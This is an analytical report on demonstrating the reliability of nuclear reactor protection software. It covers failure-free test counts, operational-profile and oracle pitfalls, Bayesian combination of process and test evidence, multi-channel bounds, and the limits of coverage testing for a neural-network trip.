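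Sizewell B shows that such a campaign is practical. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the primary protection system, without a failure, to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. The formula requires 4,603 for that claim. The 46,050 tests for the stronger claim would take 32 days at one minute each, or most of a year at ten minutes each. ONR warns that much of the effort goes into specifying the tests and building the harness, the equipment that feeds simulated signals to the computer and records its response.

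### When a test fails

Suppose one test in the campaign fails. The chance of seeing no more than one failure in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Setting this to 1 per cent, with p at 1 in 10,000, gives about 66,000 tests. One failure therefore adds about 20,000 tests, provided the program stays unchanged.

The programmer would correct the fault, because otherwise the dutyholder would be installing a reactor trip with a known fault. The 66,000 figure would then no longer apply, because a different program passed the earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much damage a bad correction can do. The surest way to show that a correction did no harm is to run the new version for a long time without failure. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore expect testers to start again from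 zero.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) allows an exception if someone can justify why a change leaves the earlier data valid. Suppose the program passed 40,000 tests before it failed, and an analyst proves that the correction affects only readings that none of those tests produced. The new program would then have passed the same 40,000 tests. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on analysing the code, and one overlooked side effect can invalidate it. If a full campaign takes a month, restarting is usually the better choice.

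Restarting the tests for each new version gives an inadequate system more chances to pass by luck. If ten successive versions each have a pfd of exactly 1 in 10,000, each has a 1 per cent chance of passing 46,050 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10 per cent. A safety case that reports only the final, failure-free test campaign overstates how much confidence the evidence justifies. Inspectors should ask how many earlier versions failed and why.

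### What can make a clean result misleading

The formula assumes that each test is drawn at random from the demands the plant will make. Choosing tests this way requires a correct operational profile, meaning the range of demands and the frequency of each. To build one, engineers have to identify the events that could raise the pressure, estimate how often each happens and calculate how the plant would respond.

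Suppose they think fast pressure rises make up 1 demand in 100,000, when the true figure is 1 in 100. A campaign of 46,050 tests then has a 63 per cent chance of containing no fast rises. If it contains none, the trip passes every test and the dutyholder claims a pfd of 1 in 10,000, although the true pfd is a hundred times higher.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate the effect of such an error. In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests cover five classes of demand and support a pfd of about 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The testers expected the rarest class to make up 0.2 per cent of demands, so they gave it only six tests. After six passes, the chance of failure within that class could still be as high as 39 per cent. If the class really makes up 10.2 per cent of demands, the system's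 pfd could be as high as 39 per cent of 10.2 per cent, or about 4 in 100, which is forty times the original bound.

Adding just 300 tests of the rare class lowers the worst case to about 2.2 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests of every class increases the total number of tests by half, and the original bound then holds despite an error of that size in any of the five. A team testing the pressure trip should therefore run far more fast pressure rises than it expects the plant to produce.

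The tests must also be independent. Suppose a team has 460 recordings of plant faults and plays each one 100 times with slight electrical noise added. If the program responds identically to every copy of a recording, the 46,000 tests count as only 460, which supports a pfd of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubt about independence in the calculation and still obtain a conservative bound.

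One test can influence the next through what the program stores in memory. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs and fails when the counter passes 65,535. It would pass 46,050 tests in a row but still be certain to fail later. ONR therefore calls it essential to show that the system starts every test in the same state. This is fairly easy for protection systems, because staff normally reset them after a trip.

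But the identical state also has to be realistic. In the plant, the trip computer may run for months before a demand arrives. If testers restart it before every one-minute test, they will never see a fault like the Boeing 787's counter, which overflowed after 248 days. Bishop and Povyakalo state that accelerated testing works only if the response to a demand does not depend on how long ago the system was reset. The testers have to establish this from the code or by including some tests on computers that have been running for a long time.

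Finally, the testers need a correct test oracle, the means of deciding whether each response was right. If the oracle randomly overlooks half of all failures, the true pfd could be twice the calculated bound, but doubling the number of tests compensates for this. If the oracle shares the program's mistake, for example because both are based on the supplier's specification, no number of tests will reveal the fault.

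A reactor trip is a favourable case here too, because every simulated fault in the campaign should end in a trip. The testers still have to check that each trip came in time.

### Systems that run continuously

For a system that works all the time, testers count hours in place of demands. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). The same reasoning as before gives

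t ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ,

or about 4.6 / λ hours at 99 per cent confidence. A rate of one dangerous failure in a billion hours therefore needs 4.6 billion failure-free hours. One computer would take about 525,000 years to accumulate them.

ONR does not accept statistical testing for continuous systems. It gives no reason, but the assumptions are clearly harder to satisfy. A control computer does not receive separate demands and seldom returns to a fixed starting state, so its behaviour at any moment can depend on everything that has happened since it started. Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance that one copy will run for two hours.

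Daniels and Tudor reject statistical claims for software more generally. They argue that a program's chance of success is rarely the same on every run, because its memory and surroundings change, so the usual models are too optimistic. Their examples are good reasons to distrust a bare count of successful hours. They are less damaging for the pressure trip, where engineers can reset the computer, list the demands and check each assumption separately, but the criticism applies in full if the dutyholder has done none of this.

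### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Two papers from the early 1990s explain why nobody can demonstrate such rates before a system enters service. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, begin with a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

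Butler and Finelli then examine ways engineers have hoped to shorten the testing. One is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove faults, then extends the curve to predict future rates. They applied such a model to data from six programs. For the first, the model predicted that programmers would reach the target after removing 23 faults, but that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. The figures for the other five ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

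Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli show that running the tests faster than real time could work for a system that receives inputs very rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing. A flight control computer receives about ten inputs a second, so this approach would save no time.

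A reactor trip can meet a target that looks as severe as an aircraft's. One unprotected pressure fault in 100,000 years is about one in 880 million hours. The dutyholder can support this target with 46,050 tests because the plant needs the trip only once in ten years, so the tests represent 460,000 years of demands. Most of the safety comes from this low demand rate, which the dutyholder must justify with evidence about the plant.

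A third approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. But suppose two versions fail together once in 10 million hours because their programmers made similar mistakes. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they took this as proof of independence, they would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of more than 300.

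Butler and Finelli conclude from this case that experiments on less reliable programs can disprove a model of joint failures but cannot confirm it for extremely reliable ones. Confirming the model would take at least as much testing as confirming the system directly. The same problem applies to any shortcut that relies on an untested assumption about rare failures.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a rational observer should believe. Suppose someone with no prior opinion of a program watches it run for t hours without failure. Under their model, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failure is

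t / (t + s).

The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. An observer must watch it run for a billion hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more. Someone who tests it for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million must have more or less believed, before testing, that it would last that long.

A developer's good record doesn't justify that belief. By a similar calculation, if ten projects out of ten have met their targets, the next has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target and a 1 in 12 chance of missing it by an unknown amount. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence would help, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

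Neither paper shows that software this reliable cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini don't think the aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours is unreasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure in 30 years. They argue that even if a supplier met the target, nobody would know until the aircraft had flown for a very long time.

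Cheap computing has weakened one part of this case. If 1,000 machines each simulated flight at 1,000 times real speed, they would cover 4.6 billion hours in about six months. The result would be valid only if the simulated weather, sensors and pilots matched the real ones, even for events that occur once in a billion hours. Engineers have hardly any data on events that rare, so the simulation would have the same problem as the original test.

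Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing before service cannot give a low enough bound for avionics. In the summary of his paper in Adelard's *Research papers*, he argues that a dutyholder can still claim a higher level of safety because something outside the software may prevent a failure from becoming an accident, and because engineers correct faults once failures in service reveal them. This is a fair point about the total number of accidents over a fleet's life, but it works best when crews survive the first failure and engineers quickly understand it. The second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, before Boeing had corrected MCAS.

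### Building a system bound from component tests

Even a demand-based system can be hard to test as a whole. Bishop and Povyakalo report that at both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, the testers could get the hardware for only one component of the protection system. ONR wants the tested configuration to be identical to the one in use, and asks for a justification where a system has several channels.

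Testing the components separately and multiplying their failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) instead assume the worst possible overlap between failures. Suppose three computers run different programs, and the reactor shuts down if any two call for it. The system fails when two or more computers fail on the same demand.

In the worst case, computers 1 and 2 fail on exactly the same demands, a fraction q of the total, and computer 3 never fails. The system's pfd is then q. Computer 1 passes n₁ separate random tests with probability (1 − q)^n₁, and computer 2 passes n₂ with probability (1 − q)^n₂. The chance that both pass all their tests is the product,

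(1 − q)^(n₁ + n₂).

This is the failure-free formula with n₁ + n₂ in place of n. The tests of both computers count because a test of either one had a chance q of exposing the shared fault.

For any other design, engineers list the smallest groups of components whose joint failure would defeat the system. They add up the tests within each group and take the lowest total, N. The bound on the system's pfd is then

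−ln(1 − C) / N.

If each of the three computers passes 23,000 tests, any two of them have 46,000 between them, and the system's pfd is no worse than about 1 in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence. If the computers pass 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000 tests, the two least-tested computers have only 30,000 between them, and the bound rises to about 1.5 in 10,000. If one computer reads the sensors for all the others, its failure alone prevents the trip, so it needs 46,000 tests by itself to support the 1 in 10,000 bound.

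Oddly, the method gives a better bound for identical programs than for different ones. If all three computers run the same program, they can only fail together, so all 69,000 tests count and the bound improves to about 1 in 15,000. With three different programs and the same number of tests, the bound is only 1 in 10,000. The bound describes the worst arrangement of faults that the tests haven't ruled out, and different programs leave more arrangements possible, so the weaker bound doesn't mean that diversity makes the system less safe. A dutyholder should not choose identical programs merely to improve this number.

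Component tests also miss failures in the connections between computers. A message that arrives late or in the wrong format may cause the system to fail even though every computer works correctly on its own. Testers would have to treat the connections as another component or test them with the assembled system. The calculation also excludes random hardware failures.

### Which integrity levels testing can support

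The two formulas give the following figures for the strongest claim in each SIL, at 99 per cent confidence.

| SIL | Failure-free tests, for a system that acts on demand | Time at one test a minute | Failure-free hours, for a continuous system | Time with 100 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 8 hours | 4.6 million | 5 years |
| 2 | 4,600 | 3 days | 46 million | 52 years |
| 3 | 46,000 | 32 days | 460 million | 520 years |
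| 4 | 460,000 | 320 days | 4.6 billion | 5,200 years |

For systems that act on demand, testing can support every claim in SIL 1 and SIL 2 without much difficulty. It can also support SIL 3, up to ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000, if the testers can automate the demands and the oracle.

The difficulty in supporting the strongest SIL 4 claim, 1 in 100,000, lies in the assumptions rather than the testing time, since ten test rigs could finish in about a month. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the oracle shares a mistake with the program, and that mistake causes failure on 1 demand in 100, this possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the expected pfd, which is ten times the claim. More tests would not reduce it. Such doubt is realistic. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents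 often turn out to be wrong. Testing therefore cannot justify SIL 4 claims stronger than 1 in 10,000 unless the dutyholder can be almost certain of the profile and the oracle.

For continuous systems, testing becomes impractical at much lower reliability levels. A hundred copies running for about six months could support the weakest SIL 1 claim, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, if the dutyholder could defend the assumptions that lead ONR to exclude such systems. The strongest SIL 1 claim would take five years, with no changes to the software in that time. From SIL 2 upwards, testing before service can expose faults and rule out very poor software, but it cannot demonstrate the required failure rate.

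## Combining process evidence with independent evidence

The formula for failure-free tests does not take into account how the supplier developed the software. A dutyholder that wants to claim 1 failure in 10,000 demands at 99 per cent confidence needs 46,050 tests, whether or not the supplier followed IEC 60880. Yet a good development process must be some evidence of reliability, and so must a thorough independent examination that finds no faults. ESS.27 requires both kinds of evidence but does not explain how an inspector should combine them.

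### Three readings of the two-part procedure

The consultancy Adelard, which wrote the 2021 report advising ONR on machine learning, found three ways to combine process evidence with independent evidence. The last column of the table adds what a gap in the independent evidence would mean in each case.

| Reading | What production excellence shows | What the independent measures show | If the independent work has a gap |
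|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete assessments | The software is fit for purpose | The software is fit for purpose | The supplier's assessment still stands by itself |
| One complete, one targeted | The software is fit for purpose | The case holds where an outsider thinks it weakest | The harm depends on whether the gap is at a weak point |
| Process and product | The supplier worked well and produced good designs, code and test plans | The software is fit for purpose | Nothing else shows that the software is fit for purpose |

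The wording of ONR's guide gives some support to each reading. It calls for an "independent and thorough" assessment, which suggests two complete assessments. It also calls for techniques that address gaps in knowledge of the system, which suggests a targeted one. Elsewhere it describes production excellence as a way to make hidden faults less likely during development, which suggests a division between process and product. The guide adds that a stronger case in one part might reduce what the other has to provide, although both must be sound.

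The benefit of having two teams each do a complete assessment depends on whether they miss different faults. Suppose each team overlooks 1 serious fault in 10. If their oversights are independent, both teams will miss 1 fault in 100. But both might believe that a sudden jump in pressure means a broken sensor. If shared beliefs like this cause half of each team's oversights, both will miss about 1 fault in 20.

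Under this reading, the outside team plans its work without knowing the supplier's results, so whether the two assessments catch different faults is partly luck. Adelard suggests it might be better to deliberately choose how the assessments differ, after seeing those results. For the pressure trip, the outside team could then notice that nobody had validated the rate limit and check it first. But a team that starts from the supplier's account of its own weaknesses may not look anywhere else.

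It also matters whether the outsiders produce new evidence. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations distinguished an independent assessment, which examines existing evidence, from a separate "leg" of a safety case, which rests on different evidence. A second person reading a test report may catch a mistake in it but cannot supply the tests it lacks. At Sizewell B, the buyer's assessors used different techniques from the supplier, so their work was both an independent assessment and a separate leg.

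### How the wording of ESS.27 changed

The two-part procedure started as an exception in the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate's 1992 principles, which included a "special case procedure" for equipment whose technology ruled out the usual ways of demonstrating integrity. Principle P179 applied this procedure to safety software, and it became ESS.27 in the 2006 edition.

Under the principle's 2006 wording, reproduced in ONR's 2008 guide, a dutyholder should show compliance with appropriate standards and practices "by a demonstration of 'production excellence' and 'confidence-building' measures". In the current version, compliance should provide "assurance of the final design", and production excellence and confidence-building appear only in the explanatory paragraphs below the principle.

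The old sentence described independent checking as a way to demonstrate compliance. This was odd, because an outside team that finds that a rate limit is wrong may have shown that a fully compliant program is unsafe. The new sentence states a better aim, but someone who reads only the principle could conclude that complying with standards is enough.

Three changes in the detail matter more in practice:

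- In 2008, production excellence included dynamic tests that could create confidence in the system's reliability. The tests no longer have to do that, and a separate paragraph recommends statistical testing for either part.
- The older guide hoped for an examination that found "no significant number of errors". The current one hopes for no significant faults, which rightly puts seriousness before number.
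- The older guide wanted independent assessors outside the dutyholder's procurement group to have financial autonomy and a route to its main board. The current section on independent measures has neither condition. ONR should restore them to protect assessors from commercial pressure.

### When a favourable result lowers confidence

*The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) presents a probability model of a safety case with two arguments. In one argument, testers run the system and an oracle judges its responses. In the other, analysts verify the program against its specification. The oracle and the specification may each be wrong, and an error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

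In an example that Littlewood and Wright considered reasonably plausible, adding verification to testing cut the doubt about the claim to a third. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than multiplying the two arguments' doubts together would give. For two independent arguments with 10 per cent doubt each, multiplying would leave only 1 per cent.

They also found that a wholly favourable second argument can reduce an assessor's confidence. By Bayes' theorem, this happens when the favourable result is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. The pressure trip shows how this could happen.

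Suppose a correct specification has to distinguish a broken sensor from a genuine fast rise. The logic is complicated, so analysts can complete a proof for only 60 per cent of good programs. It is much easier to prove that a program meets a wrong specification that discards every jump. After a clean set of tests, an assessor who sees only the reports has the following beliefs. All the figures are invented.

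| Possibility | Probability after the tests | Chance that the proof succeeds | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| The claim is false because of a coding fault | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| The claim is false because the specification is wrong | 8% | 95% | 7.6% |

When the proof succeeds, the probability that the claim is true falls from 90 per cent to 54 / 61.8, or 87 per cent. The tests had already ruled out most coding faults, so the remaining doubt was mainly about the specification, and a wrong specification would make the proof easy.

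Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this happens in real assessments. The assumption that the proof fails for 40 per cent of good programs is pessimistic, but even if it succeeded for all of them, the assessor's confidence would rise only to 92 per cent.

A process engineer's review would help more. If the engineer approves 95 per cent of correct specifications and only 30 per cent of wrong ones, approval raises confidence in the specification to 95 per cent. The best further check is therefore one that would probably fail if there were an error that the existing evidence had missed.

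### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each pfd from 0 to 1 is, and updates it as test results arrive. Few experts can honestly say how likely they think each value is. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Adelard outlines in its report, needs only one or two statements from an expert, such as that they are 90 per cent sure the pfd is below a certain value. Many priors fit those statements, and the analyst uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

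In the simplest version, process evidence gives a probability θ that the software has no fault that could make it fail on a demand. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, can be spread in any way over the possible values of the software's probability of failure on demand. Suppose the software then passes n independent, realistic tests. A bound on its probability of failure then follows in four steps.

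1. Software with no relevant fault always passes, so the chance of n passes is at least θ.
2. Software with a pfd of p passes n tests and then fails the next demand with probability p × (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. This is largest when p = 1 / (n + 1), where it is just under 1 / (e × n), with e about 2.718.
4. The chance of n passes followed by a failure is therefore at most (1 − θ) / (e × n).

Dividing the last result by the chance of n passes gives

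chance of failure on the next demand ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ × e × n).

For θ = 0.9 and n = 4,600, this is 0.1 / (0.9 × 2.718 × 4,600), or about 9 in a million.

In step 3, the worst case is a fault that causes about one failure in as many demands as the testers ran, here 1 in 4,601. A fault that causes failure on 1 demand in 10 would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and one that causes failure on 1 in 10 million would hardly matter.

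Neither kind of evidence alone would justify the figure of 9 in a million. Without tests, 90 per cent confidence in the software still allows a 10 per cent chance that it fails every time, so the bound on the chance of failure is only 1 in 10. Without process evidence, someone who considers every pfd equally likely would put the chance of failure after 4,600 clean tests at about 2 in 10,000, which is 24 times higher.

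The result does not require the software to be perfect. If the process evidence instead supports 90 per cent confidence that the pfd is below 1 in a million, the bound rises only to about 10 in a million.

However, 9 in a million is an average over the assessor's remaining doubts, while ONR asks for 95 to 99 per cent confidence that the true pfd is no worse than the claim. Adelard points out that the most pessimistic prior depends on the question. If the question is whether the pfd is worse than 1 in 10,000, the worst case is a program just beyond that value, which has a 63 per cent chance of passing 4,600 tests. The probability that the software is that bad is then

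(0.1 × 0.63) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.63) = 6.6 per cent.

The dutyholder can therefore be only 93 per cent confident of 1 in 10,000, which is not enough for ONR. The dutyholder would need about 7,500 tests for 95 per cent confidence and 24,000 for 99 per cent, whereas the ordinary test formula requires 29,956 and 46,050. The comparison is rough, because only the Bayesian figures give the probability that the claim is true, but good process evidence could save a great deal of testing if someone could justify the 0.9.

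### Where θ could come from

The obvious source is a developer's track record. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation from past successes, θ = 0.9 would require eight earlier comparable programs, all known to have had no relevant fault. Nobody has such a record, because reactor trip systems face so few demands that a program can spend its whole service life with a serious fault that no demand ever triggers.

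Adelard argues that the method fits ONR's existing principles, which allow a dutyholder without reliability data to review precedents from comparable circumstances. This helps to justify the method but does not provide a value for θ, because a precedent shows that regulators accepted a similar system, not that the system had no faults.

Independent checks could raise θ. Suppose the process evidence alone justifies 0.5, and an outside team would detect a relevant fault, if there were one, 8 times in 10. If the team finds nothing, θ becomes

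0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83.

This expresses the process-and-product reading of ESS.27 numerically. The development process sets the starting value, analysis of the finished program raises it, and statistical testing limits the effect of any remaining doubt. An analyst must not count the same evidence twice. If the expert believes in the software partly because it passed the statistical tests, the analyst cannot use those tests again in the formula.

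Someone has to judge both the starting value and the team's chance of detecting a fault. Raising θ from 0.9 to 0.99 improves the bound elevenfold without any extra testing, and a dutyholder under commercial pressure could probably find an expert willing to say 0.99. The method is more trustworthy when used to find out what someone would have to believe to accept a claim. If a claim requires θ = 0.99, an inspector can ask why the dutyholder is so sure of a definite fact about the program.

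### The limit of 1 in 10,000

ONR does not accept arithmetic of this kind as grounds for a high-confidence claim below 1 in 10,000 for a single computer-based system. It cites four sources for this limit: a safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the regulators' common position on software, the classification standard IEC 61226, and the Advisory Committee's report.

The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations traces the limit of 1 in 10,000 to the inspectorate's judgement in 1991. Inspectors thought that existing techniques could not practicably provide the demonstration needed for a claim around 1 in 100,000. Formal methods, for example, were not yet robust enough for industrial use.

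One of the sources ONR cites as an authority thus reports a decision its predecessor had already made. In 2008, ONR also cited *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992), by the Health and Safety Executive, of which the inspectorate was then part. International agreement gives the limit some weight, since other regulators were free to reject it. But according to the committee, the limit began as a judgement about what people could demonstrate, rather than a calculation from the failure rates of real software.

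The 2008 guide applied the limit only to very complex systems whose failure could cause very large radioactive releases. For other systems, inspectors could consider the most demanding figure in the SIL band, which for SIL 4 is 1 in 100,000. The current guide applies the limit to "any single computer based safety system".

It still allows an exception for the plant's risk model, where a dutyholder may sometimes use a best estimate below 1 in 10,000. The ATLAS Consortium, which ONR hired to study how these models treat software, explains that this might be necessary because most other figures in the model are best estimates, so a deliberately cautious figure for software can make software failures dominate the results. But after reviewing documents from nuclear power and other high-risk industries, the consortium concluded that no single method was sufficient to estimate software reliability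 accurately, so dutyholders have no agreed way to calculate a best estimate.

Better technology has weakened the original reason for the limit. Analysts can now prove properties of much larger programs than they could in 1991, and ONR accepts that future advances might support a stronger claim. However, neither proofs nor tests rule out a mistake in the specification they rely on, and even a small chance of such a mistake could be far larger than the 9 in a million from the formula.

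The limit is therefore still reasonable, even though its exact value is a matter of judgement. It also improves designs, because a dutyholder that cannot claim more for one computer has to provide another means of protection, which is worth more than a stronger argument about the computer it already has.

### Why claims for two computers do not multiply

Sizewell B's two protection systems together had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10 million. According to ONR, the typical calculation multiplied a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the computer-based primary system by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary system. The justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

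If both systems had been computers, multiplying their failure probabilities would have been unsafe even with separate teams, languages and processors. Some demands are harder to program for than others, so programs written by teams that never communicate still tend to fail on the same ones, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*.

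Suppose fast pressure rises make up 1 demand in 100, and 1 team in 10 handles them wrongly. Every team handles everything else correctly. The average pfd of one program is

0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000.

Two separate teams both make the mistake 1 time in 100, so the average pfd of a pair is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000.

Multiplying the two pfds would have given 1 in a million, which is a hundred times too optimistic. The teams worked independently, but their programs' failures are linked because the same demands are difficult for both.

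Experiments support the same conclusion. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran 27 programs written to the same specification on a million tests. The programs failed together far too often for independence to be credible. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations drew on this work for a rule of thumb that diverse software improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. By that rule, two computers with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 each would together achieve about 1 in 100,000, whereas multiplying their pfds, which assumes independence, would give 1 in 100 million.

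A little doubt about independence has the same effect. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that two such computers fail together no more often than independent systems would. If the assessor is wrong, the two might always fail together, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The 10 per cent chance of this adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability that both fail, which is a thousand times the product of the two claimed failure probabilities.

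ONR regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question despite much research. It expects a simple hardware system wherever a function needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 and its failure could cause a large release. It may still accept two diverse computers as a special case, if each satisfies ESS.27 and someone independently assesses everything that could make both fail.

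### A second channel that may be perfect

Simple hardware can fail too, so it is not obvious why its claim may be multiplied with another system's when a computer's may not. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations says that only a very simple system gives people any confidence that it is free of some kinds of design fault. It says the case for the pair should therefore rest on this simplicity, not on statistical independence.

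Littlewood and Rushby (2012) turned this idea into a formula in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. Channel A is complex and has a pfd of a. Channel B is so simple that it may have no design fault at all, and b is the probability that it has one. If either channel can shut the reactor down, the pair fails only when both fail, and a design fault can defeat B only if B has one. So

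chance that both fail ≤ a × b.

Multiplying is valid here because b concerns whether B has a design fault, which does not change from one demand to the next. If a is known, learning that B has a fault gives no further information about whether A will fail on a randomly chosen demand. The bound also makes the worst-case assumption that a faulty B fails on every demand on which A fails.

For example, if A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a design fault, the bound is 1 in 100,000. If B were a computer with θ = 0.9, b would be 0.1 and the bound would rise to 1 in 10,000. A complex second channel therefore does little to lower the bound, however many tests the channel has passed.

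Sizewell B's target of 1 in 10 million was much harder to reach. If the primary system's probability of failure was 1 in 1,000, the secondary system's probability of random failure and the chance that it had a design fault could total at most 1 in 10,000. Engineers would therefore have to be at least 99.99 per cent sure that the design had no faults. Such confidence is conceivable only for equipment simple enough for them to examine every state it can be in.

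In reality, nobody knows a and b exactly, and the doubts about them may be connected. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding C, the probability of some shared misconception that would make both channels fail:

chance that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) × a × b,

where a and b are now the assessor's estimates if there is no such misconception. If C is even 1 in a million, the total is ten times the Sizewell B target, however good the two channels are. The formula pessimistically assumes that a shared misconception defeats both channels on every demand, but a less severe one could still dominate the result. If the plant's fault analysis set the safe pressure too high, for instance, the programmers and the hardware designers would both have used the wrong trip limit, and neither channel would act in time.

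## Process standards for machine learning components

People wrote all the software discussed so far. An engineer can find the wrong rate limit because someone put it in a specification and someone else typed it into the code. In a machine learning component, developers choose the general form of a calculation and a computer fits the details to data. The finished system can therefore contain a false assumption about pressure jumps that nobody wrote down, which is a problem for standards that work mainly by controlling what people write.

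### A neural network that signals a shutdown

Suppose a supplier offers a different kind of trip for the same reactor. It uses 40 sensors that measure pressures, temperatures, coolant flows and neutron levels, and takes two readings from each, the latest and the one from a second earlier. Ten times a second, a neural network turns these 80 numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the computer signals a shutdown if the score is above 0.5. This design is attractive because several small changes together can reveal a fault, such as a leak, before any single reading passes its limit.

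The network has two layers of 64 units called neurons, and one more neuron that produces the score. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the 80 inputs by its own set of weights, adds up the results and one further number, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The second layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. The network contains 9,409 adjustable numbers in total.

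To train the network, the supplier assembles examples of plant readings, each labelled with the right answer, "shut down" or "keep running". Most come from a simulator because real faults are rare. The network's adjustable numbers start at random values. A training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and slightly adjusts every number to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The supplier then freezes the network so that it does not keep learning in the plant. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe this kind of development as experimentation, because developers who are unhappy with the result collect more data or change the settings and train again.

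Suppose the training examples include hundreds where a broken sensor makes the pressure reading jump and the label is "keep running", but none where the pressure really rises that fast. The network may learn to ignore jumps. It would then fail on the same demands as the program with the wrong rate limit, but no reviewer could point to the line of code that causes the failure.

### Which conventional demands survive

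The supplier can write down only some of the requirements. It can specify that the network must signal a shutdown within half a second of any fault on the plant's list, but it can't specify exactly which combinations of 80 readings indicate a fault. If it could, it would probably program that rule instead of using a network. The examples supply the rest, so Ashmore and colleagues treat the data as an encoding of the requirements.

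Some networks do have a full specification. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers have a mathematical definition of the right behaviour and only need to check whether the network matches it. Terrier adds that a simulator can also serve as the specification. This might suit the reactor network, because the right answer could be "shut down" whenever the simulated plant would otherwise pass a safety limit. A process engineer would then examine the simulator, since the network would learn any mistake in it.

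In the conventional trip, an inspector tracing code to requirements can ask which requirement the figure of 160 bar came from. Terrier contrasts this with a neural network, where nobody can generally trace the final value of an adjustable parameter back to an initial requirement.

The network's design also cannot be made readable. Its 9,409 numbers would fit on about 20 pages, but a reviewer could read every one without discovering that the network ignores jumps. The program that runs the network is very easy to read. It does the same 9,280 multiplications for every decision, so it always finishes, takes about the same time and never needs to request more memory. It could satisfy the coding rules of IEC 60880 more easily than most hand-written protection software, but that would be little evidence that the network makes the right decision.

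Coverage measures fail more completely than any other demand. The program has three steps:

1. For each neuron, multiply the inputs by the weights and add up the results.
2. If the total is negative, replace it with zero.
3. After the last neuron, signal a shutdown if the score is above 0.5.

A single test that ends in a shutdown runs every line. With 128 neurons in the two layers, some totals will almost certainly be negative and others positive, so the same test covers both branches of step 2. A second test, which ends without a shutdown, completes the branch coverage. Since each decision has only one condition, these two tests also achieve MC/DC, the criterion that DO-178C requires only for the most critical aircraft software. An untrained network full of random numbers could achieve the same coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer make the same point about aircraft in *Finding Common Ground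 for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, noting that one test case can produce 100 per cent coverage.

Testers could count something more informative, such as the combinations of neurons that output zero. But 128 neurons have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Many of these can never occur, but the rest may still be far too many to test. Even testing each combination once would not show that the network gives the right answer for every input that produces that combination.

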